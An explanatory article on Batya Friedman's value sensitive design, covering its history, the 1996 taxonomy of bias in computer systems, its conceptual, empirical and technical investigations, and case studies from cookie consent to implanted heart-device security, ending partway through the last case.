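# Value Sensitive Design: Batya Friedman's Method for Bringing Human Values into Technology

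## What is value sensitive design, and where did it come from?

Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account while designing technology. Batya Friedman, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, has developed it with colleagues since the early 1990s. Designers who follow it ask whom a system will affect and what matters to those people, then use the answers to guide technical choices, such as which results a screen shows first or what a database records. They do this through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations alongside ordinary engineering work.

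*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019), the book-length account of the method, defines value as "what is important to people in their lives" and puts moral and ethical concerns first. In 1997 Friedman had limited the term to matters of human welfare and justice, which excluded preferences such as tea over soda. By 2006 she and two colleagues had widened it to whatever a person or group considers important in life, and their examples included morning tea. The current definition keeps that wide scope but again emphasizes morality.

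Friedman and Hendry consider the values of anyone a technology significantly affects, and they call these people stakeholders. Designers in the 1990s mostly spoke of "users", which leaves out people who are affected by a system but never use it. Direct stakeholders interact with a system, while indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. Doctors, nurses and insurance companies are direct stakeholders in a medical records system because they work with it. Patients are indirect stakeholders because they may never log in, yet a wrong entry or a leaked file can seriously harm them. Society at large may also be an indirect stakeholder, since such systems can change the cost of health care.

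These labels describe roles, and one person can hold both. A police officer is a direct stakeholder when she drives a patrol car with a video camera and an indirect stakeholder when a colleague's car films her on an evening walk.

### The gap around 1990

Around 1990, personal computers, commercial internet services and the new World Wide Web were bringing computing from universities and large companies into homes. Four research communities were already studying computers and values, and Friedman and Hendry explain the new method by what each of them lacked. Computer ethicists were mostly moral philosophers, who used existing moral theory to clarify questions about privacy, for instance. Social informatics researchers were social scientists, who studied how work and communication changed after an organisation installed a system. Research in both fields explained much about the trouble a system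 might cause but gave engineers little guidance on what to build instead.

The other two communities did build technology, but for the workplace. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work designed tools for fairly small groups of professionals and focused on workplace values, mainly cooperation but also privacy, ownership and trust among colleagues. Participatory design grew up in Scandinavia, where strong unions and co-determination laws gave employees a say in how firms ran, and it involved workers in designing the systems they would have to use. Neither field covered people outside the workplace, such as patients or children with home computers. This account comes from the founders of value sensitive design and makes the gap look rather tidy, though they limit it to that period and note that participatory design has continued to develop since.

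Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn took a first step in a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible computing. They argued that computers cannot bear moral responsibility, but that a design can obscure this, either by reducing people to mechanical roles or by making a machine seem like a person with its own intentions. They then discussed technical features that designers might use or avoid, and called for research into how people reason about such questions. Friedman and Hendry trace the method's three investigations to that paper.

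Friedman introduced the name in a 1996 article for the magazine *Interactions*. "User-centered" and "human-centered" design were fashionable labels at the time, and she considered "value-centered" and "value-based" design. She rejected both because they seemed to imply that values would dominate every other consideration. She chose the more modest "sensitive" because she wanted engineers to keep the technical methods that already worked and consider values alongside them. The term lost its early hyphen and capital letters as people outside the founding group adopted it.

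The year after, Friedman edited a collection called *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, published by CSLI Publications. Roughly half was new, and the rest reprinted important articles from recent years, including the 1992 agency paper. One section, "Practicing Value-Sensitive Design," dealt with small decisions, such as whether to eliminate a hardware switch, which John Tang discussed in his chapter. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington in Seattle, where the three set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab.

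Friedman was teaching computer science at Colby College when the 1997 collection appeared. Accounts that place the method's origin at the University of Washington in the 1980s have both the place and the decade wrong. The university's Information School credits its professors with pioneering the method on its *Value Sensitive Design* page, which is fair for the landmark studies listed there, but the earliest of those dates from 2002. The method's name and the paper with the most lasting influence outside the field are both older.

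### "Bias in Computer Systems"

Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published that paper in 1996. They examined 17 computer systems from fields such as banking, medicine, education and law, relying in most cases on published literature rather than access to the systems. They sorted the biases they found by source, generalised the sources into categories, and tried the categories on further cases.

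Their opening case is a pair of airline reservation systems, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. Travel agents typed in a customer's requirements and got back a ranked list of flights. In the 1980s rival airlines complained to the US Justice Department that the ranking was biased. Both systems favoured journeys on a single carrier. For example, a traveller might fly American from Phoenix to New York and then continue to London. She would have to change planes in New York whichever airline she took across the Atlantic, but the system would rank the American flight to London above the British Airways one. Foreign airlines had few flights inside the United States, so this repeatedly put them at a disadvantage. The display added to the problem by showing only two to five options at a time, since agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

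Statisticians use the word "bias" neutrally, for any slant. Friedman and Nissenbaum use it only for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. A system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. By this definition, a credit program that turns down people who never pay their bills is not biased, but one that marks down applicants for having ethnic surnames is.

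A system must meet both parts of the definition to count as biased, and Friedman and Nissenbaum give an example that fails each part. In the first, a random glitch corrupts the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. The result is unfair to the applicant, but the system is unreliable rather than biased, because a second glitch would be no likelier to hit the same group. The second example comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A software error made the American Patriot missile system less accurate the longer it ran, and at least 28 Americans died at Dhahran when it failed to stop an Iraqi Scud. The error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't count it as bias because it did not treat one group unfairly relative to another. The definition does not measure how much harm a system does, so a trivial fault can count as bias even though this lethal one does not.

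They then divide bias by where it comes from, and the reservation systems can illustrate all three sources.

Preexisting bias exists in people or institutions before anyone writes the software. If an airline's managers had wanted rivals lower on the list and ordered a ranking rule that put them there, the bias would be preexisting. Such bias can also enter unintentionally, through attitudes a designer shares with everyone else.

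Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or from the way programmers solve a technical problem. If a small monitor forces a list of flights onto several screens, any ranking rule that regularly puts the same airlines on the later screens will cost them business, whatever the programmer intended.

Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, usually some time after the design is finished. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a reservation system for airlines that all fly domestic routes. A rule that favors single-carrier journeys treats these airlines alike. Later the system's owners admit international airlines, and the same rule puts them at a disadvantage.

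The same ranking rule can thus belong under any of the three headings, depending on its history. The history matters because each case needs a different fix. The first needs new instructions from the client, the second a different display, and the third a review of the old rule.

Each category has subdivisions, which the paper illustrates with short examples, some of them hypothetical.

| Category | Where the bias comes from | Example |
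|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | An individual | A client writes personal racial prejudice into the specifications for loan software |
| Preexisting | Society | Educational software appeals more to boys than to girls |
| Technical | Computer tools | A transplant database favours the patients who appear on its first screens |
| Technical | An algorithm out of its context | A program lines up planes for take-off by the alphabetical order of their airlines |
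| Technical | Random numbers | A flawed generator for rationing a scarce drug favours people near the end of the list |
| Technical | Turning human matters into formal rules | Software advises defendants on plea bargains as if the law had one unambiguous reading |
| Emergent | New knowledge | A medical system for AIDS patients has no means of taking in new discoveries |
| Emergent | Users with different expertise | A bank puts a cash machine full of written instructions where few people can read |
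| Emergent | Users with different values | A mathematics game rewards competition, and its pupils come from a culture that prefers cooperation |

### The residency match and two other cases

Three systems are discussed in more detail. The best known is the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which assigns graduating American medical students to their first hospital posts. Students and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm matches them. Critics had said that the algorithm favoured hospitals whenever the two sides' preferences conflicted. An example with two students and two hospitals, each with one post, shows how.

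| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | North Hospital | South Hospital |
| Ben | South Hospital | North Hospital |
| North Hospital | Ben | Ann |
| South Hospital | Ann | Ben |

No student and hospital rank each other first, so someone has to accept a second choice. If the hospitals make the offers, North offers its post to Ben and South offers its post to Ann. Neither student has a better offer, so both accept and the procedure stops. Both hospitals get their first choice and both students get their second. If the students apply instead, Ann applies to North and Ben applies to South. Both posts are empty, so both hospitals accept, and the students get their first choices while the hospitals get their second.

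Economists call both outcomes stable because no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they have. In the first outcome, Ann would prefer North, but North prefers Ben, whom it already has. Since both outcomes are stable, the order of the steps determines which one results, and in the 1996 match the hospitals largely went first.

In May 1997, after two years of controversy in which student groups pressed for reform, the NRMP's board voted to adopt an algorithm in which applicants propose, starting with the 1998 match. In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) describe how they designed it and compared it with the old one on the real preference lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants would have gone to a different post, and most of those would have done better under the new algorithm. The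 match still works this way, and the NRMP's current guide, *The Matching Algorithm*, describes it as "applicant-proposing".

The conflict is total in the small example but nearly vanishes among more than 20,000 applicants, partly because when hospitals want broadly the same students and students want broadly the same hospitals, few stable alternatives remain. The size of the market also matters, because nobody can interview everywhere. In Roth and Peranson's simulations with unrelated preferences, 15 hospitals on each student's list and more than 10,000 applicants, the order of proposing again changed the result for fewer than 0.1% of applicants. In a market of about 100 posts, with lists of no more than ten, it changed the result for about 2%. The critics were right about which side the algorithm favored, but the bias would have affected hardly any applicants. Someone who finds a bias by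 reading an algorithm still has to measure its effect, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories don't help with that.

They found a second bias in the match, against couples. Few married couples sought posts together when the scheme began in the 1950s, but the number grew as more women entered medical school. The algorithm served these couples badly because it placed one partner first and then put the other in whatever post was left nearby. This is emergent bias, since it arose from a change in the students after the program was in use. The administrators later revised the algorithm to place couples more fairly, which the paper presents as an example of responsible maintenance.

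The second long case is a scheduling algorithm for shared computers. Each new command gets a short burst of processing time. If it does not finish, it joins a queue that the machine serves only when no new commands are waiting. People with short jobs get quick answers, but someone with a long job may be kept waiting for as long as the machine is busy. This disadvantage results from a reasonable attempt to keep the machine responsive, not from anyone's prejudice.

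The third example, the British Nationality Act Program, was a prototype that encoded the 1981 law on who counts as a British citizen. The Act recognized a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but a woman as the mother of all her children. The programmers copied this rule faithfully, so the program reproduced the law's bias. The program was also designed for users who knew nationality law, so an untrained adviser at a counter might take its answer as final and never tell an applicant about other routes to citizenship.

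### Remedies, and the categories since

Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed remedies for each of the three sources of bias. To counter preexisting bias, designers should start when they negotiate the specifications with the client, learn which biases are common in the world, and include people they might otherwise overlook in field tests. They should also avoid signalling anything by hue alone, because some users are colour-blind. To counter technical bias, they should picture the algorithm and the interface in use. For example, an alphabetical list is easier to search, but a random order gives every entry a fairer chance. To counter emergent bias, they should design for the settings they can reasonably foresee, state plainly whom the system is for, and act when the setting changes. These remedies had not been tested. Friedman and Nissenbaum's larger proposal was that people should judge a system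 by its freedom from bias as well as its reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

Thirty years later, researchers mostly use the paper for its categories. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, credits Friedman and Nissenbaum as the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025) applies the three categories to geographic AI under the European Union's AI Act, and *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) draws on them to study people who ask language models whether they have ADHD. Search results are a close modern parallel to Sabre's first screen. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of ways to make ranked lists fairer, counts the steep drop in visibility from the top of a list to the bottom as technical bias. It treats searchers' trust in the top results as a source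 of emergent bias, because that trust comes to shape what they consider a satisfactory answer.

The categories sometimes overlap. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) calls the taxonomy a good starting point but too coarse for present debates. If a system works badly for people who have had little access to technology, the bias could be preexisting, because the inequality was there before the system, or emergent, because the designers expected more capable users. Finding the source of a bias also doesn't determine who is to blame, which the same paper treats as a separate question.

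Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, report a more practical complaint, that machine-learning research on fairness concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects the scheme's other two kinds, technical and emergent bias. The reason is that preexisting bias lends itself to statistics, as Dobbe and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, since a researcher can look for it in a dataset. To find technical or emergent bias, someone has to learn how people use the system and how it affects its setting.

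## How do the three kinds of investigation work together?

Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the standard description of the method in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the 2006 paper that widened the definition of value. They call the method tripartite because it combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers are supposed to repeat these investigations, so that what they learn from users can change both the software and the definitions they started with.

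This approach assumes that technology and people influence each other, a position Friedman's group calls "interactional". They think that a device's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, while the outcome also depends on what people want to do with it. They therefore reject both the view that designers build values into a device which then imposes them on everyone and the view that society alone decides what a device does. A screwdriver is made for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it is useless as a ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account but hard for any of them to keep a hospital visit private. People react to such features, and designers revise the next version in response.

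One kind of investigation isn't enough because Value Sensitive Design is based on the premise that software features and society both shape the outcome. Designers can therefore influence the outcome by changing the software, but they can't learn everything they need by studying the software alone.

### What each investigation does

| Investigation | Typical questions | What designers examine | What they produce |
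|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Whom does the system affect? Which values are at stake, and which should win when they conflict? | Values and groups of stakeholders | Working definitions and criteria |
| Empirical | How do people understand these values? Do they act as they say they do? | Individuals, groups and larger social systems | Evidence about judgements and behaviour |
| Technical, on an existing system | Which values do its features help or hinder? | The technology itself | An assessment of the features |
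| Technical, on a new system | Which mechanism would support a given value? | The technology itself | A design or working software |

The definitions a team chooses in its conceptual work determine what it will later measure. When Friedman, Kahn and a colleague studied trust online, they borrowed from the philosopher Annette Baier. In their definition, people trust others who could harm them when they believe those others won't. A US advisory board on computing had used the word differently, for systems that perform as expected in areas such as security and reliability. An online shop that never crashes and quietly overcharges its customers would do well on reliability, but the customers would be wrong to trust its owners.

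For empirical work, designers can use any method from the social sciences, including interviews, surveys, experiments and physiological measurements. They may also study organisations, for instance by asking what a company rewards its engineers for. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. In their example, an older person considering a home video system doesn't mind relatives knowing that she has visitors, but does mind them knowing who the visitors are. Asked why, she explains that she might have a new friend, which is none of the family's business. Her first answer shows a conflict between the family's wish for reassurance and her wish to control information, and her explanation shows what privacy means to her.

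A technical investigation can analyze an existing system, such as a video link between offices. A blurred picture tells colleagues little more than that someone is at her desk, while a clear one also shows what she is doing. The choice of picture therefore settles a trade-off between her privacy and the group's awareness of who is around. A designer can also decide first which value should take priority, then build a system that supports it. The researcher Fuchs did this in 1999 with a notification service for people working together, in which one member's wish for privacy overrode the others' wish to know what that person was doing.

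Technical analysis and empirical research both involve observation, but researchers observe the technology in the first and people in the second. For example, listing the information in a browser's warning is technical analysis, while asking users what they took the warning to mean is empirical research.

### Cookies and informed consent

An early project on web browsers shows how the investigations inform one another. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores through a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. A third-party cookie comes from an organisation other than the site being visited, such as an advertiser. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites collecting identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

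Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the concept of informed consent. They drew on sources such as the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of principles for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria:

- Disclosure: the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to be expected.
- Comprehension: the person interprets that information correctly.
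- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the decision.
- Competence: the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to give consent.
- Agreement: the person has a reasonably clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten then used the criteria to assess two existing browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, over five years from 1995. They found that the browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for refusing them. They also identified six remaining problems and proposed remedies. The clearest failure was the default setting. In 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user, who could hardly be said to agree without knowing there was a choice.

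The browsers also had less obvious faults. They disclosed some facts about a cookie but not what good or harm it might do. They could warn a user that a site wanted to store a cookie, but not that a site wanted to use one or why. Internet Explorer also left users to decline third-party cookies one at a time. Because users could still decline them, a reviewer who checked only whether users had a choice would have missed this problem.

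The team then built a new design by modifying Mozilla, the open-source relative of Netscape's browser. They added three types of mechanism. The first kept users aware of cookies without demanding their full attention. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. (Many colour-blind people confuse red and green, and Friedman and Nissenbaum had warned designers in 1996 against signalling by hue alone.) The other two offered information about cookies, and controls for managing them, when they became relevant. For example, a user could click on an entry in the sidebar to manage that cookie immediately.

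When the team tested the software with users, it found a gap in the original concept. Early versions supported informed consent but made the software less usable. People who must constantly answer questions about trivial risks may stop paying attention before a serious one arises. If the interruptions become unbearable, they accept or refuse everything by rote, as many do with today's cookie banners. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires a system to meet the other five without unduly diverting people from what they were doing.

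This is the best example of the method's iterative nature, because evidence from users changed the definition as well as the interface. It is weaker evidence of success. Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, and their account does not include the number of people in the user tests or any measure of how much better those people understood cookies afterwards. The team built a browser designed around informed consent, but it is unknown how many people would have given better-informed consent with it.

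### A window for one person, a camera for another

The cookie project concerned the consent of computer users, while a second project also involved people who never used the technology. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wondered whether a screen could give workers in windowless offices some of the benefits of a view. Earlier research had linked views of nature to lower stress and quicker recovery from surgery. The team mounted a high-definition camera on a university building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a 50-inch plasma display that covered an office window about 15 feet below the camera.

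The main experiment had 90 participants. Thirty worked in the office with its real window, thirty with the display, and thirty with the window curtained off to make a blank wall. The researchers gave participants cognitive and creative tasks, recorded their heart rate, and tracked their gaze second by second. Preliminary results seemed promising because people looked at the display as often as at the real window.

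In *A plasma display window?*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) measured how fast people's heart rates fell after mild stress. Heart rates fell faster with a glass window than with a blank wall, but a plasma display was no more restorative than the wall. Participants who looked through the glass for longer also tended to recover faster, while those who looked at the display for longer did not.

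A flat picture lacks real depth, and the view does not shift as the viewer moves. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers thought a more likely explanation was that participants knew the view was not as real. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the display differed from the window in both respects. With only 30 people in each group, it could also have missed a small benefit.

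*Office Window of the Future?* describes a more enthusiastic response from people who had such displays in seven inside offices during a 16-week field study. They reported feeling better, thinking better and being more connected to nature and the community around them. Because these are self-reports from only a few offices, they do not overturn the heart-rate finding, though they may reflect benefits that a heart monitor would miss. Kahn (2011), in *Technological Nature*, concluded from the whole line of research that technological nature is better than no nature but not as good as real nature, although the heart-rate experiment supported only the second part of that conclusion.

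The occupants of the seven offices also worried about the people on the screen. The team had already identified these passers-by as indirect stakeholders in its first conceptual work, and had set out to get their views. For *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) surveyed 750 people in the plaza, telling them that their faces and gestures were recognisable on a screen in someone's office. About half were surprised. Some 22% thought the display violated their privacy. Of those, 72% wanted a law against it, and 36% would still have felt violated if there had been a large sign about the camera.

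The survey then asked where it would be acceptable to show the picture. Opposition rose from 24% for an office with a window in the same building to 47% for an apartment half a mile away. Among respondents whose answers varied with the situation, 80% rejected that single apartment, while only 66% rejected thousands of homes in the same city. A designer who assumed that privacy is just a matter of limiting the audience would not have predicted this. The interviews suggest that respondents objected less to the large audience because someone in it might see an accident and come to help, whereas a lone viewer nearby might be a stalker.

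The team also interviewed 120 people: 30 passers-by, 30 people in the office with the display, and 60 in the same office who had to imagine it. The table gives the percentage who found each use "not all right".

| Use of the live picture | Men watching the display | Women watching the display | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in an office with a window in the same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
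| Shown in an apartment half a mile away | 0 | 53 | 21 | 47 |
| Shown in thousands of homes in Tokyo | 7 | 40 | 27 | 57 |
| Shown in millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 47 | 40 | 50 |
| Recorded | 53 | 79 | 60 | 93 |

Men who sat in front of the display hardly objected to anything short of recording. Men in the plaza and men who only imagined having the display objected more. Women's answers did not differ significantly whether they were watching or being watched. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, especially to stalking and physical danger, and bring that concern to more of their roles in life. They had searched 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 with empirical findings on privacy, none of which analysed gender.

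Each column covers only 15 people, so the individual percentages are rough, and nine in ten interviewees were aged 18 to 25. In the survey, which is more reliable, women also objected more than men in every situation. A company that tested this product only on its users, and mostly on men, would probably have concluded that almost nobody minded.

Both groups of stakeholders matter to the final judgement. Passers-by lose some privacy, and if the heart-rate result is right, the display helps the office worker less than its inventors hoped. The technical investigation is the weakest part of the project. Friedman and colleagues drew up a guideline that architects should keep real nature within view, but they do not describe a redesigned display that would protect the people in the plaza, for instance by blurring them.

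### Whose values go into the software?

Both projects dealt with a few values that the researchers had chosen early. That was impossible with UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more if, for example, it builds a railway or limits its outward growth. Residents and officials disagree fiercely about such plans. Some want walkable neighbourhoods, while others want room for business or less government.

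Borning and his colleagues separated these stakeholder values from the ones the project itself would support, which were fairness, accountability and democracy. To respect democracy, the software should not favour or rule out any stakeholder's values in advance. Users therefore choose from a large set of indicators, such as the acres of rural land lost each year, and compare plans by the ones they care about.

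The commitment required a more detailed map, because simulating walking takes much finer detail than simulating car traffic. The team did the extra work because a program that couldn't represent walking would have favoured drivers before anyone had voted. For accountability, the team published its source code and tested the model against history. It ran the program from 1980 to 1994, using 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, and compared the forecast with the jobs that actually existed in 1994.

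The 2006 paper distinguishes only between the project's values and the stakeholders'. The method's website, in *About VSD*, adds the designers' personal values as a separate category. This is useful in a case like this one, because a programmer who loves trains may campaign for a new line as a citizen, but the forecasts should not depend on who writes the code.

### Which investigation comes first?

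Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that the method makes designers start from concepts. Designers who begin with a definition, or with a ready-made list of values like the one in the 2006 paper, may find the values they expected and miss what matters to the people they are studying. Le Dantec's group wanted empirical work to come first, so that the values would emerge from people's lives. Friedman and her colleagues reply that any of the three investigations may come first.

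The 2006 paper partly supports this reply. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to start with the value, technology or context of use most central to their work. The cookie project started with a value, and UrbanSim with a technology and the planning process around it. Whichever they start with, though, the practical steps begin with identifying stakeholders, which Friedman and colleagues call part of "the initial conceptual investigation", and interviewers are told to work out beforehand what a topic such as trust entails. The cookie and display projects both opened with conceptual work. Le Dantec's group had described the usual practice fairly, even if the rules allowed something else.

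The plaza study gives some idea of how much the order matters. The researchers had settled on privacy before they spoke to anyone, and they concede that their questions may have heightened concern about it and underplayed benefits such as security. But they let interviewees explain themselves and built their categories partly from the transcripts. Privacy was only one of the ten kinds of reason they identified, and among people who objected to the display, the most common reason was the lack of informed consent. The researchers still heard other concerns after starting from a concept, but they heard them in answer to questions about a camera and privacy. An open conversation about life on the plaza might have raised different concerns.

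## How does the 2019 book help designers find who is affected and handle conflicting values?

A team can start with any of the three investigations and still not know whom to interview, or what to build when the people interviewed disagree. Much of the 2019 book offers practical help with these problems. Friedman and Hendry devote one chapter to theory and one to 17 methods, 14 of which had already appeared in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, a long article by Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017). The next chapter covers ten application areas, including social robots, bus information and waste water treatment, each described by researchers who work in it.

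Some of the methods help a team identify the people a technology affects. In one, participants label a wooden peg doll for each group they can think of and arrange the dolls on a large sheet of paper. They might put the central groups in the middle and draw broken lines between groups in conflict.

A larger set of methods uses interviews, sketches, prototypes or stories to find out what people care about. In one project, homeless young people wrote short stories about how a mobile phone might keep someone safe. A woman wrote that a "weirdo" was less likely to pick her up while she was hitchhiking if she held a phone to her ear, which works even if the phone is dead. A man thought phones didn't keep people safe, because anyone who called the police about a crime might get beaten up later for snitching. A designer who saw the phone only as a way to call for help could easily have missed both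 points.

Other methods help a team analyse what it has heard and choose between designs. Two of the three methods added since the article extend the planning horizon to decades. For example, Rwandans living in the United States filled in a timeline of the past century and the next one before they sketched information systems to help their country recover from the 1994 genocide.

### Finding the people affected

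Friedman and Hendry describe two recurring roles among indirect stakeholders. A bystander is someone near a person using the technology, such as a bus passenger who has to overhear a stranger's intimate phone call. The same passenger may be glad of the stranger's phone in an emergency. A "human data point" is someone whose details end up in a system they can't inspect directly, such as a driver whose number plate is recorded by a camera at a junction.

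Because stakeholders are defined by role, researchers can ask one person to take several roles. In a study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, participants answered first as the parent of a monitored teenager and then as the parent of that teenager's friend. A father who is happy to track his own son may feel differently when another family's app picks up what his son says. The analysis can also reveal stakeholders nobody had considered at the start. A team studying a phone app for bus passengers identified the drivers as key indirect stakeholders.

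Friedman and Hendry advise designers to list as many indirectly affected groups as they can and then cut the list. They recommend giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly, particularly if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Both priorities are sensible, but they can conflict. For example, a hospital scheduling system might save 10,000 patients a few minutes each but take away 40 cleaners' free weekends. Designers following this advice would keep both groups on the list but would still have to decide which should prevail.

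The book acknowledges that it has no "principled framework for whom or what to include" or for weighing one group's interests against another's. The list of stakeholders also has no natural end, because once a team counts a product's energy use and supply chain, nearly everyone on Earth has some stake in it. In practice, most projects have stayed with fairly local settings.

Power also complicates the matter, since assembly-line workers may have little control over a system that governs their day. Designers should let such people contribute with as little risk to themselves as possible, and find representatives or advocates for those who can't take part. They should also give reasons for leaving a group out so that outsiders can dispute those reasons, though the resulting list may still be unfair.

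### From trade-offs to tensions

Value sensitive designers first spoke of design trade-offs. Friedman and Hendry came to think this term leads designers to assume that a gain for one value must be a loss for another, and so to look only for solutions of that kind. The next term was "value conflict", which still conveys opposition but leaves open whether either value has to lose. For example, an office that wants both privacy and security can run a local network with no internet connection, though its staff then lose access to everything outside it.

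The book's preferred term is "value tension", which points designers towards a balance that keeps each value intact. For example, a system might let people post some kinds of information anonymously but require a named source for others. The founders cite only their own experience as evidence that this wording broadens thinking. They also accept that some trade-offs are real regardless of the wording.

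The book's newspaper example is more persuasive about the harm of ignoring a tension between values. Reporters liked to keep drafts to themselves until they were ready, while editors wanted to know how stories were coming along. A new computer system favoured the editors by giving them access to reporters' files without permission or notice. When the reporters found out, some of them began to hide their drafts in files with obscure names, which partly restored their privacy.

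Friedman and Hendry suggest looking for an action that people can support for different reasons. Software that runs a dishwasher and a water heater outside peak hours may suit both someone who wants to save money and someone who wants to save energy, even if they disagree about which matters more. If no design seems acceptable, the team can wait for a better idea or a change in circumstances. Waiting prolongs the present arrangement for the people it already harms, a drawback that Friedman and Hendry don't dwell on.

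### Value dams and flows

The book's most definite guidance on choosing between designs is a procedure called value dams and flows. The team asks stakeholders to rate a set of design options. It first removes every option that even a small share of them strongly object to (the dams), then favours the remaining options that many people like (the flows). Researchers have usually set the threshold for a dam at around 7–10% of the people asked, but Friedman and Hendry call the right figure an open research question.

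Here is an invented example. A hundred residents of an apartment building rate four features for a new entry system.

| Feature | Residents who like it | Residents who strongly object |
|---|---|---|
| Door camera that every resident can watch | 70 | 12 |
| Temporary entry codes for visitors | 61 | 3 |
| Phone alert when a parcel arrives | 48 | 1 |
| Loudspeaker that greets residents by name | 9 | 30 |

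With a threshold of 10%, the team drops the loudspeaker and the camera, even though the camera is the most popular feature, and builds the entry codes and the parcel alerts. With a threshold of 15%, the team keeps the camera and ranks it first. People's opinions are the same in both cases, so a team that picks its threshold after seeing the ratings can pick the result.

The percentages also depend on whom the team asks. The camera would film couriers every day, but none are among the hundred residents. Suppose the team adds five couriers, and all five strongly object to a feature that the residents don't mind. They make up less than 5% of the new total, so the feature stays. The procedure protects a minority only if it makes up a large enough share of the sample, which makes the unsolved problem of whom to include more serious.

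Dams and flows also evaluates each option as it is, so a team that used only this procedure would drop the camera feature. But the 12 objectors might accept a camera feed that only the person whose bell is ringing can see. To find out, the team would have to ask them why they object and then redesign the feature, as the language of value tensions recommends.

### Sharing code in a large company

In a project published in 2007, Jessica Miller, Friedman and two colleagues used dams and flows to design CodeCOOP, a system in which programmers at a large software company could share code and answer one another's questions. Such systems often fail because a few people do most of the work while many others benefit. Contributors may get little reward, and both they and the people asking questions may worry about their reputations.

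The team treated the company's rules as part of the design. It surveyed stakeholders about possible technical features, such as anonymous posts and public usage statistics, and management policies, such as counting contributions in an employee's annual review. Friedman and Hendry have found that people struggle to balance two values in the abstract, such as by setting a slider between reputation and trust. A question about a specific feature works better. For example, respondents might rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply.

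The team used the answers to drop some options and rank the rest. Because contributors bore most of the burden, it optimised the features and policies for them. The unit for which the team built CodeCOOP adopted it, and management decided to release it across an organisation of more than 30,000 software engineers.

This is better evidence than a prototype, since employees used the system in their ordinary work and a company thought it worth extending. But it doesn't show how much dams and flows contributed. The team also had management's cooperation on incentives, which may explain much of the success, and the decision to offer the system to 30,000 people doesn't show how many used it.

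### Security for implanted heart devices

The second case concerns a tension between security and safety in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which doctors can adjust by radio. In 2008 researchers showed that an attacker with cheap, home-made equipment could change the settings on one model of defibrillator or make it deliver a large shock. A password would keep attackers out, but it could also keep out an emergency team at an unfamiliar hospital, which has to switch off a defibrillator before operating so that it doesn't shock the patient.

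In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues showed mock-ups of eight security systems to 13 heart patients in Boston. The patients' average age was 68, and 11 of them gave usable overall ratings.

| System | How it works | Like | Dislike | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | Has a password engraved on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
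| Visible tattoo | Stores the password as a barcode on the skin | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | Does the same in ink that shows only under black light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Basic wristband | Blocks strangers while the patient wears it and allows access when it comes off | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency wristband | Also calls 911 in a cardiac emergency and warns of strong magnets | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Customised wristband | Also has a function the patient picks, such as a watch | 0 | 4 | 1 |
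| Self-opening implant | Senses an emergency and allows access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Contact device | Obtains a temporary key when staff hold it against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Patients' reactions to the tattoo show why the team needed to ask them. Security specialists had often suggested it at conferences, because a patient can't leave a tattoo at home. More than half of the patients disliked it. One, who was Jewish, said that "a tattoo on the arm to me means a concentration camp." Another disliked the impression a tattoo would give other people.

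With 11 people, each answer is worth 9%, and each system except the contact device was disliked by at least two people. Strictly applying the usual threshold would therefore have meant choosing the contact device, which only three patients liked.

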